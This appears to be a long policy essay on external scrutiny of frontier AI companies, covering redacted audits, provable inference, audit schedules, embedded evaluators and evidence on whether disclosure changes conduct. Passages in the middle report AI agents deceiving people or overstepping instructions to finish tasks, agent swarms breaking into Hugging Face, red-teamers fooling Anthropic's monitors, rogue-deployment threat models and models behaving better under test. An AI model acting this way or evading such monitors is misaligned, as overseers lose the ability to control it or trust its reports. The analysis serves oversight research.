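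Even an honest description of a redaction may have to be vague. METR found some of the November redactions difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Giving such redactions an expiry date, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposes, would help. Readers would know when they could check the judgement they had been asked to trust, and an examiner would know that its work would eventually be checked.

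Cotra accepts that intellectual property and limited time will prevent outside investigators from sharing everything. In the Hugging Face investigation, she and her colleagues explained their methods but did not publish their code or the prompts they gave their analysis agents. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret that incident about as well as she can. That is a demanding standard for a redacted report, and METR's November assessment plainly does not meet it.

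### Tiers and secure rooms

Tiered disclosure gives different groups different amounts of information. The public might receive the conclusions and most of the evidence, a regulator the confidential measurements, and a small team of examiners the training records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a version of this approach. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

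Tiered disclosure works well for most of the reasons for secrecy, because few of those reasons apply equally to every audience. But Anthropic's version has no tier for the government, and the Illinois law only partly fills the gap, because the state automatically receives only the redacted audit. If a company's chosen evaluators are the only outsiders with the full evidence, no other outsider can tell whether they have misread it. A second evaluator or a regulator's own specialists could catch such a mistake if they also had the full evidence.

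Every additional recipient gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit for public models. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that no sensitive information was accessed in either incident. It called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. A developer could fairly cite them as a reason to control how an evaluator stores the developer's secrets, but not as a good reason to refuse access, because the developer can keep the most sensitive material on its own premises.

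Lawyers have long worked with that arrangement in patent disputes. American courts often let one side's experts inspect the other side's source code on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked or supervised room, and print only a limited number of pages. The Illinois law similarly lets developers require auditors to read material on site and restrict the notes they take.

A secure room works better for a document of a few hundred pages than for the records of an AI company. The Hugging Face investigators had so much text that they needed AI agents to analyse it, and a person with a pencil and one disconnected computer couldn't have done the same work. A room for auditing frontier AI would need substantial computing power and tools that the auditors could trust. The developer would probably supply both, and might be able to see which files the auditors opened and guess what they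 suspected. Strict limits on notes would also leave a later reviewer with little to check the auditors' work against.

### Proving which model answered

An auditor who tests a model may have no way to know whether the company serves customers that model or a cheaper one. Cryptography can help, because it can prove a fact about a secret without revealing the secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a reply came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights.

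The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that no longer matches if the model's weights change. For each reply, the company then produces a proof that a model matching the commitment generated the text. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor. If an auditor had tested the committed model, a customer could confirm that the audited model wrote the reply. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists other uses that Anthropic has in mind, including helping regulators confirm that companies serve only approved models, or that they are using their chips to answer users rather than to train new models.

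The overhead of such proofs has fallen quickly. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described them as thousands of times slower than ordinary use of a model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of about 72 times for FlashProve on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, or 94 at the heaviest load tested. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

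Proving every reply would be far too expensive, but an auditor could ask afterwards for proofs for a random sample. Proving one reply in a thousand would add roughly 7% to the cost of computing. If a company had used the wrong model for 1% of its replies, the chance that a sample of 500 contained none of them would be less than 1%.

FlashProve isn't ready for that job. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than an AI agent uses in a long task. Solberg (2026), who built a competing system, explains in *Sable* that by default FlashProve checks only one token, the one the model rated most likely to come next. An optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard. Commercial models usually choose among several likely tokens with some randomness, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice. A company could also cut a reply short, and the proof would treat the shortened reply as complete.

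Another problem is that FlashProve proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, while companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point rounding can differ slightly from one machine to another, and a small difference can change the next word. Solberg cites Anthropic's finding that the whole-number version's top choice of word differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of texts. Song (2026) therefore objects in *FlashProve-Next* that an honest company that served the ordinary model might be unable to prove some of its own replies.

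The alternatives involve different trade-offs. Sable checks every word, including the random choices, and handled a sequence of 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are much larger, and each one reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model, so he recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. Song's design works with the ordinary floating-point model by checking random pieces of the computation. But under its default settings, a company could skip just under half of the heavy computation, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass.

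Someone must also check that the software correctly implements the mathematics. FlashProve's designers verified the protocol with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match.

Better versions may fix most of these faults, but a proof about weights would still leave out much of what an examiner needs to know. It can't show that the committed model is safe or why Anthropic's research has accelerated. It also wouldn't have exposed the gap on the company's contractor platforms, which ran the intended models without the filter around them.

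## What makes scrutiny continuous

Even if a company could prove that it still serves the model an auditor tested, the audit could go out of date in other ways. The weights can stay the same while the company gives the model a web browser, sets a thousand copies to work together, or switches off a filter. Customers also find new uses for the model. An auditor might find in March that a model can't help much with a cyberattack. By June, that may still be true of the chatbot but false of the same model working as an agent, with a command line and several days to keep trying.

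Much of the danger also arises before there is a product to audit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final version of a model is not enough. A misaligned model could do its worst damage inside the company, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether monitoring covers every place where staff run the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

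Apollo wants to do this kind of work inside companies, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its case. Nearly all the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, so a check at release would not have covered them. METR had reached a similar view by January 2025, when it published a note on why testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, according to its *Updates*.

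### Four schedules

An examiner can check a model when the company releases it, carry out audits at fixed intervals, investigate after something has gone wrong, or monitor constantly.

A check at release can find dangerous abilities in the version customers are about to get, while the company can still delay the release. But the examiner usually has little time. METR, for example, had ten business days to examine Claude Mythos 5.1. The check also misses models that never reach customers and any changes the company makes afterwards.

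A periodic audit can cover the whole company, including its internal models and procedures, and it happens whether or not there is a launch. Its weakness is the gap between visits. Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked biological filters from May 2025 to April 2026, so an auditor who came at the start of each May could have missed the problem. A fixed date also lets a company tidy up beforehand, although the preparation did some good at AstraZeneca.

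After something goes wrong, investigators know where to look and can go much deeper than an auditor who has to cover everything. But the review can't start until someone notices the problem, and OpenAI was unaware of the Hugging Face break-in for about a week.

In constant monitoring, software follows what AI agents do, and often what they write while reasoning, and alerts people to anything suspicious. Only constant monitoring is fast enough to interrupt an agent. However, the company normally runs the monitors, and they can fail without anyone noticing. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, also successfully. People therefore need to test monitoring periodically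 by trying to defeat it.

### One year of OpenAI models

An annual audit can quickly fall behind new models. METR lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. An auditor who examined GPT-5 on the first date and returned exactly a year later would arrive after both later evaluations.

The audited model would have been the newest of the three for 104 days. For the other 261 days, over 70% of the year, OpenAI would have had a newer model that the auditor had never seen. Judging by the version numbers, there seem to have been other models in between, so the true share is probably higher. A customer who consulted the audit in July 2026 would have read about a model at least two models behind the newest.

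Checks at release would have picked up both changes, and METR did carry out such checks. But METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol appeared on 26 June, the first day of the period that OpenAI later let the Hugging Face investigators examine. Within weeks, agents running mostly on a different, unreleased model had broken into another company. The investigators published their findings at the end of August, after the imaginary auditor's second visit. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so monitoring those training runs might have raised an alarm well before the attack.

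The schedules are therefore poor substitutes for one another. For example, more frequent release checks do not address a complaint that nobody watches a company's internal agents.

### Conclusions that lapse

One proposal is that auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions lapse. The auditor of GPT-5 might have written that the finding held until August 2026, or until OpenAI released a model that beat GPT-5 by a set margin on named tests, gave GPT-5 a new kind of tool, or removed a listed safeguard, whichever came first. Once the finding lapsed, nobody should cite the old audit as evidence that the new system was safe until someone had checked again, though the lapse wouldn't mean that the system was dangerous.

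When an auditor's conclusion should lapse depends on the reasons for it. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed in October that Anthropic's models posed a low risk, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. Their judgement should therefore lapse once the company has considerably more capable models, even if its safeguards haven't changed. If an auditor relied on a filter instead, a change to the filter should end the judgement, even if the model is the same.

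Setting the thresholds is difficult. If every software update voids the audit, people will soon ignore the warnings, but if only a dramatic change does, the conditions add little. The company will also usually be the first to know that a condition has been met, and if it doesn't want its audit to lapse, it has a reason not to run the test that would show this. Finally, the conditions can't include a change that nobody has thought of. Anthropic could not have told an auditor about the gap on its contractor platforms, because it didn't know the gap was there. An expiry date is a crude protection against such surprises, but it applies even when nobody has noticed them.

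### The Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried assessing companies on a schedule that wasn't tied to any release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public details it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

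METR assessed the companies rather than individual models. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. That depends partly on the models and partly on how much freedom staff give them and who monitors them.

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

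METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to benchmarks that try to measure a model's inclination to misbehave.

The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most advanced models needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so people could probably catch them by reading that reasoning. Real monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality. The METR employee who played a misbehaving model had disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been able to read the employee's notes and brainstorming, as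 they could with a model that had to plan in writing.

METR concluded that the agents of February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It set no formal conditions under which its conclusion would lapse, but it specified the dates the conclusion covered and warned that it would not stay true for long.

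Readers can't use the report to compare the four companies. METR let them anonymise or remove non-public information about themselves, and it deliberately avoided inviting comparisons of their capabilities or safety. Readers learn that monitoring varied in quality, but not which company's was worst. METR's private reports could presumably support some of those comparisons. Omitting the comparisons probably helped persuade the four rivals to take part, but it also spared the weakest company embarrassment.

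Companies could also leave without explanation at any time before they approved the release of their information, so outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company started the process and dropped out. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Evaluators inside the company

A month-long exercise leaves the other eleven months of the year uncovered. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that Dario Amodei committed Anthropic on 12 September to having outside evaluators at the company all the time.

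In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development: progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. Under his three-step plan, each frontier company would first give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on standards and speed, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. The embedded evaluators come first because without them nobody could verify that a company was keeping a promise to slow down. They would report incidents, check whether the company followed its safety practices, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model.

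Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team can use roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but that Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It may share architectural details if they matter to a risk assessment and someone at the company explicitly approves.

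METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards without the company's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in certain predefined categories, and decides what belongs in them. In return, METR can state publicly what access it had and whether it thought a redaction was justified. These terms are better than those for the October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, which the company could have vetoed. Anthropic's right to redact is also narrower than it was for METR's November assessment, when it could remove anything non-public. The heavy redactions in that assessment are therefore a poor guide to how the new terms will work.

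METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic gives other evaluators less information. In the most restricted of its three access tiers, it decides what they see and must approve what they publish. Anthropic is working with SecureBio on biological risks and with the consultancy Accenture on tests of models and safeguards. It pays Accenture directly because the pooled or government fund it would prefer doesn't exist yet.

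Other developers have so far promised more than they have delivered. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge is looser than a promise of employee-like access, since a company could keep it by commissioning an ordinary test.

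On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will examine training, OpenAI's tests and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which staff will work on site to judge whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

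Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought OpenAI had plausibly met its commitments under the White House Accord, but not Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He praised the choice of evaluators and hoped the pilot would lead to something fuller.

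By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its project. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that this could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo could say so because it had insisted on the right to explain its work's limits publicly. Without that right, an inconclusive result in the spring might have looked like a clean one.

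### Bank supervisors and guests

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison is good with respect to information. A bank understands its own risks better than any outsider who reads its accounts, so American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks year-round. A frontier developer has the same advantage over an evaluator who gets ten days with a model.

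METR has much less authority than bank examiners. American law entitles federal examiners to see a bank's records, and the bank can't ask them to leave. Their agencies can order it to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. No law makes METR's access permanent, though Nolan's article describes it that way. Karpf objects more broadly to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

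Unlike bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential, METR can publish its findings and complain in public if Anthropic obstructs it. Ending the arrangement after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, which has presented it as a model for the industry. That gives METR some protection, but less than a statute would, and the embarrassment would matter least to a company already in serious trouble.

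Legislation could narrow the difference. Amodei's first essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, made them one of five principles for a law on frontier AI. A legal right of access would stop a company from expelling evaluators it disliked. But the evaluators, or a regulator behind them, would also need power to act on what they found if they were to resemble bank supervisors. Illinois's annual audits will be compulsory, but they won't put anyone inside the company between visits.

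Examiners who have legal powers and work on site can still miss a problem. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office in 2012, while dozens of federal examiners were working full-time at the bank. METR has six people at a company with thousands of employees, where the company's own AI models now do much of the work.

### Going native

An examiner who spends years in a company may come to see things as its staff do. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners as too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. One interviewee reported seeing this happen within three weeks of starting the job.

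This can happen without corruption, because resident examiners depend on the staff for explanations and favours, eat lunch with them, and hear a sensible reason for every shortcut. They may also hope to work there one day. In AI, the pressure exists even before examiners become resident. METR disclosed that its need for good relations with the four companies had affected its Frontier Risk Report. It had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and had sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. METR stood by those conclusions and deserves credit for its candour, but small concessions like these could grow over a long stay.

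Bank regulators move examiners to a different bank every few years. This limits friendships between examiners and bank staff, but it wastes what the examiners have learned about the bank. An AI evaluator may need months to learn where the evidence is, so replacing one or two members of a team at a time would preserve more knowledge. OpenAI's rules for its pilots include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which other industries use to stop examiners from moving straight into jobs with the companies they examine.

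Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. If Anthropic claims that its monitors cover every internal agent, a single unmonitored agent refutes the claim, even if the evaluator likes the people responsible. This approach would help less with vague claims, such as that hidden misalignment is "unlikely", because a sympathetic evaluator could interpret them generously.

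Several evaluators at one company could also check one another, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. Anthropic says it eventually wants more than one team with METR's level of access, each publishing its own analysis. A second team would be most useful if it arrived later and came from a different organisation, because it would not yet be used to things the first team had stopped noticing.

Colleagues outside the building could do some of this too, by questioning the resident team's reasoning before the team publishes. But to prevent leaks, Anthropic's terms separate the six from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects the company's secrets and makes it easier for the six to visit other developers' offices later without bringing those secrets in a colleague's notes. However, the colleagues best placed to tell the six that they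 have become too trusting can't see the evidence the six rely on. A small exception would let one or two senior METR staff read that evidence without working at Anthropic's offices.

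## Whether scrutiny changes what companies do

An evaluator who spends a year inside a company, keeps her independence and finds a serious fault hasn't yet made anyone safer. Someone still has to fix it. Company codes generally take for granted that openness leads to better conduct, but the argument has five steps:

1. The company releases information, or an outsider obtains it.
2. Someone can understand the information.
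3. They judge it against a standard.
4. They have the power to act on that judgement.
5. The company changes what it does.

If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, openness would change a company's conduct only about a third of the time. A company can also improve before any scrutiny begins because it expects to be examined. AstraZeneca's managers, for example, started discussing the company's AI principles before their audit began. But this effect also depends on the later steps, because a company that expects no consequences has little reason to prepare.

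### Seeing without power

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise this argument in *Seeing without knowing*, which describes ten limits of transparency as an ideal. The most damaging to the argument is that transparency can be disconnected from power. Publicity is supposed to shame people into behaving better, but it works only on those whom exposure can hurt. Their example is data brokers, who trade in personal information and have so far withstood calls for openness. If bad practices continue after everyone knows about them, the public may just become more cynical.

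Ananny and Crawford also object to the idea of looking inside a system at all. An algorithm works together with data, staff, customers and institutions, so someone can inspect one part closely and still misunderstand the whole. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms are a good example, because the models and the filters both worked and the fault was in how the company had connected them.

The objection shows that openness is not enough, though it may still help. Ananny and Crawford accept that seeing a system's workings can provide insight and prompt further investigation. In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue more constructively that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience. Frontier AI has a small one. Bloggers and researchers read system cards closely and argue about them within days, so the second and third steps are working better than the fourth.

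### O'Neill on trustworthiness

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of extracts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) doubts that publicity produces honest information. She argues that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth", in a passage that Nguyen (2022) quotes and defends in *Transparency is Surveillance*. Her examples include head teachers and employers who write bland, uninformative references.

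Nguyen adds that the demand for public justification can damage expert judgement. Experts often act on reasons that outsiders can't follow. If they must explain themselves to everyone, they may invent reasons that sound acceptable, or do only what they can easily defend. For instance, an experienced safety researcher might distrust a model because of small oddities in its behaviour, but find a benchmark score much easier to put in a public document.

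O'Neill also thinks that raising trust is the wrong aim. People should trust the trustworthy and no one else. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, use the example of Bernie Madoff, who took billions of dollars over almost two decades from investors whom more trust would not have helped. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argues that audits aren't worth having if they encourage people to trust the untrustworthy.

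The best reply to O'Neill is that an outside examiner doesn't have to rely on what an institution chooses to write about itself. They can read logs and private drafts, and report confidentially to a regulator. In Anthropic's August risk report, the reassuring public summary of how much AI had sped up research is the kind of careful wording O'Neill worries about, but METR noticed the problem by comparing the summary with the private version. Her objection therefore applies much more strongly to publication than to examination, and she has never argued for secrecy.

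Madoff's fraud also shows how the argument from openness can fail at the fourth step. The analyst Harry Markopolos studied Madoff's reported returns, concluded that they were impossible, and began warning the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2000. He had the information, understood it and knew what honest returns looked like, but he couldn't inspect Madoff's books. The SEC could, and it examined Madoff's business more than once before he confessed in December 2008, but it never confirmed with an independent party that the trades had taken place.

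### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For years, the best evidence that disclosure alone could change conduct came from restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades, which restaurants displayed to customers on cards. The grades met every condition in the argument: they were public and easy to understand, an inspector had already applied the standard, and a diner who disliked a grade could eat elsewhere.

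Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. They estimated the fall in admissions by comparing the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California. If admissions had fallen by 30% in Los Angeles and 10% elsewhere, for example, they would have attributed roughly the 20-point difference to grading. This assumes that the two areas would otherwise have followed the same trend. They also checked admissions for digestive disorders unrelated to food, which grading shouldn't affect.

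Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared, and officials or commentators cited the drop in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The three researchers had themselves assumed the finding was right, and worked on food safety for three years before re-examining it.

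Ho and colleagues reproduced the original result, then extended the hospital data from five years to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer record showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit southern California before grading began. Illness in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and was already falling when grading started. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, none of which had changed its restaurant grading, they found almost the same "effect".

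They also objected to the statistical model, which assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend in the comparison area. When they dropped this assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect of grading was no longer distinguishable from zero. The same happened when they kept the whole state as the comparison but counted campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning.

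Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. Admissions in Los Angeles had fallen markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that grading might have had benefits beyond the county. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho answered that such benefits would also undermine the original method, and that adding two more years of earlier data removed the effect.

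The critics have the better case, since a policy introduced in 1998 can't explain a decline that started around 1994. But they did not re-examine the findings about inspection scores and customers. Grading may well have made restaurants cleaner on inspection day, or made inspectors more generous, without a detectable effect on illness. Similarly, an AI company may improve its score on a published benchmark without a matching improvement in how its systems behave in use.

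Disclosure can also change conduct for the worse. Ho and colleagues cite a study of report cards for cardiac surgery, which concluded that the way hospitals selected patients left patients as a whole worse off. A hospital can lower its published death rate by turning away the sickest people.

### Facial analysis, tested twice

A more encouraging case comes from AI. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. All three programs did worst on women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies: Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese firm Megvii.

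Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and described the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named.

| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
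| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within months, and the programs improved most for the group the first study had highlighted. This is good evidence that the publicity had an effect. It isn't conclusive, because Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, which might have been improving too. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so it didn't measure how much the programs improved on other faces.

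The conditions were unusually favourable. Anyone could buy access to the programs, so the researchers didn't need the companies' permission. The measure was simple and let readers compare competitors directly, and few people would defend a product that failed one group of customers twenty times as often as another. The fix was also fairly cheap and made the product better. But lower error rates didn't settle whether companies should sell such programs at all. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire tools for inferring gender, age and emotion from faces.

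An outsider looking for hidden aims in a frontier model has almost none of these advantages. The outsider needs the developer's help, there is no agreed way to measure hidden aims, and the remedy might be to delay the developer's most valuable product.

### New York's hiring-tool law

New York City tried to make this kind of publicity compulsory. Its Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

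In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output largely determines a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualifies. If an employer has posted nothing, a job applicant can't tell whether it uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance".

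The penalty for publishing nothing is also small, at most $500 for a first violation, while a published ratio of 0.5 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. A lawyer might sensibly advise an employer in doubt to interpret the law narrowly and not publish.

The city did little to change that calculation. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters went to the wrong place. The law therefore failed at the first step because employers mostly released nothing, and it would often have failed at the third and fourth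 steps even if they had released something.

### The Belfer study

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, looks for similar evidence about frontier developers. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

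Most findings don't call for a response. For example, a model may be good at chemistry or refuse every harmful request. The researchers therefore kept only adverse empirical findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might reveal a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. That left 211 findings, 179 of which met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

They then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86%.

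This result is based on the public record, so a company that fixed a flaw without announcing it would count as not having responded. So would one that announced a new filter without mentioning the evaluator who prompted it. Developers sometimes have good reason not to announce a fix, because an announcement can show attackers where to look. A company might also have a convincing argument that the evaluator was wrong, but that wouldn't count as a mitigation. And some findings date from shortly before the study's cut-off, which left companies little time to respond.

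Nobody knows how many quiet fixes there were. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have responded to 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies disclose AI risks, has the same weakness, and its researchers acknowledge that relying on public documents probably makes them underestimate what companies do. They invited corrections from 178 companies, which is a sensible way to catch undocumented work, though somebody would still have to check the answers.

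Any fixes the companies made without documenting them would improve their safety record much more than their accountability record, because the evaluator wouldn't know whether to test again and other developers with the same flaw would learn nothing from the repair. A documented fix may also fail, so the 25 remaining findings aren't necessarily successes.

Governments responded even less forcefully. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. In Gujarat, by contrast, pollution auditors reported to a regulator that could close factories, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most.

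Other reviews give little reason to think public criticism is enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but judged them to have "weak teeth". Some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. According to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an outside review found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

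### A duty to reply

The least intrusive remedy is to require a company to reply to an evaluator's findings and document how it corrected the problems, after which the evaluator would test again, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. This would expose most of the undisclosed fixes that the Belfer study couldn't detect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses publishing an evaluator's findings alongside the developer's response. It also warns that developers could use exit clauses to block adverse findings, since a developer that can end the arrangement before publication may never have to respond.

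American transport safety has long had a version of this duty. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it can't force anyone to follow them. When it addresses one to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether it will comply and, if not, why. The board publishes its recommendations, tracks the responses, and says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

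AI developers might be less cooperative. The board has decades of credibility, and the department has legal power over airlines and manufacturers. An AI company that was required to reply could send only vague assurances. But even a refusal would be informative if the company had to give reasons that other experts could examine, and retesting would reveal some of the promises the company hadn't kept.

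### Customers and insurers

Buyers can apply pressure without waiting for a law. Businesses that buy cloud services already ask suppliers for independent security reports, and they could ask AI developers to show that they have dealt with an evaluator's findings. This should work best when the fault would harm the customer, as when a model leaks confidential files. It would work less well for catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on people who never bought the product. Even a bank that switches to a safer AI supplier remains exposed to whatever its former supplier builds.

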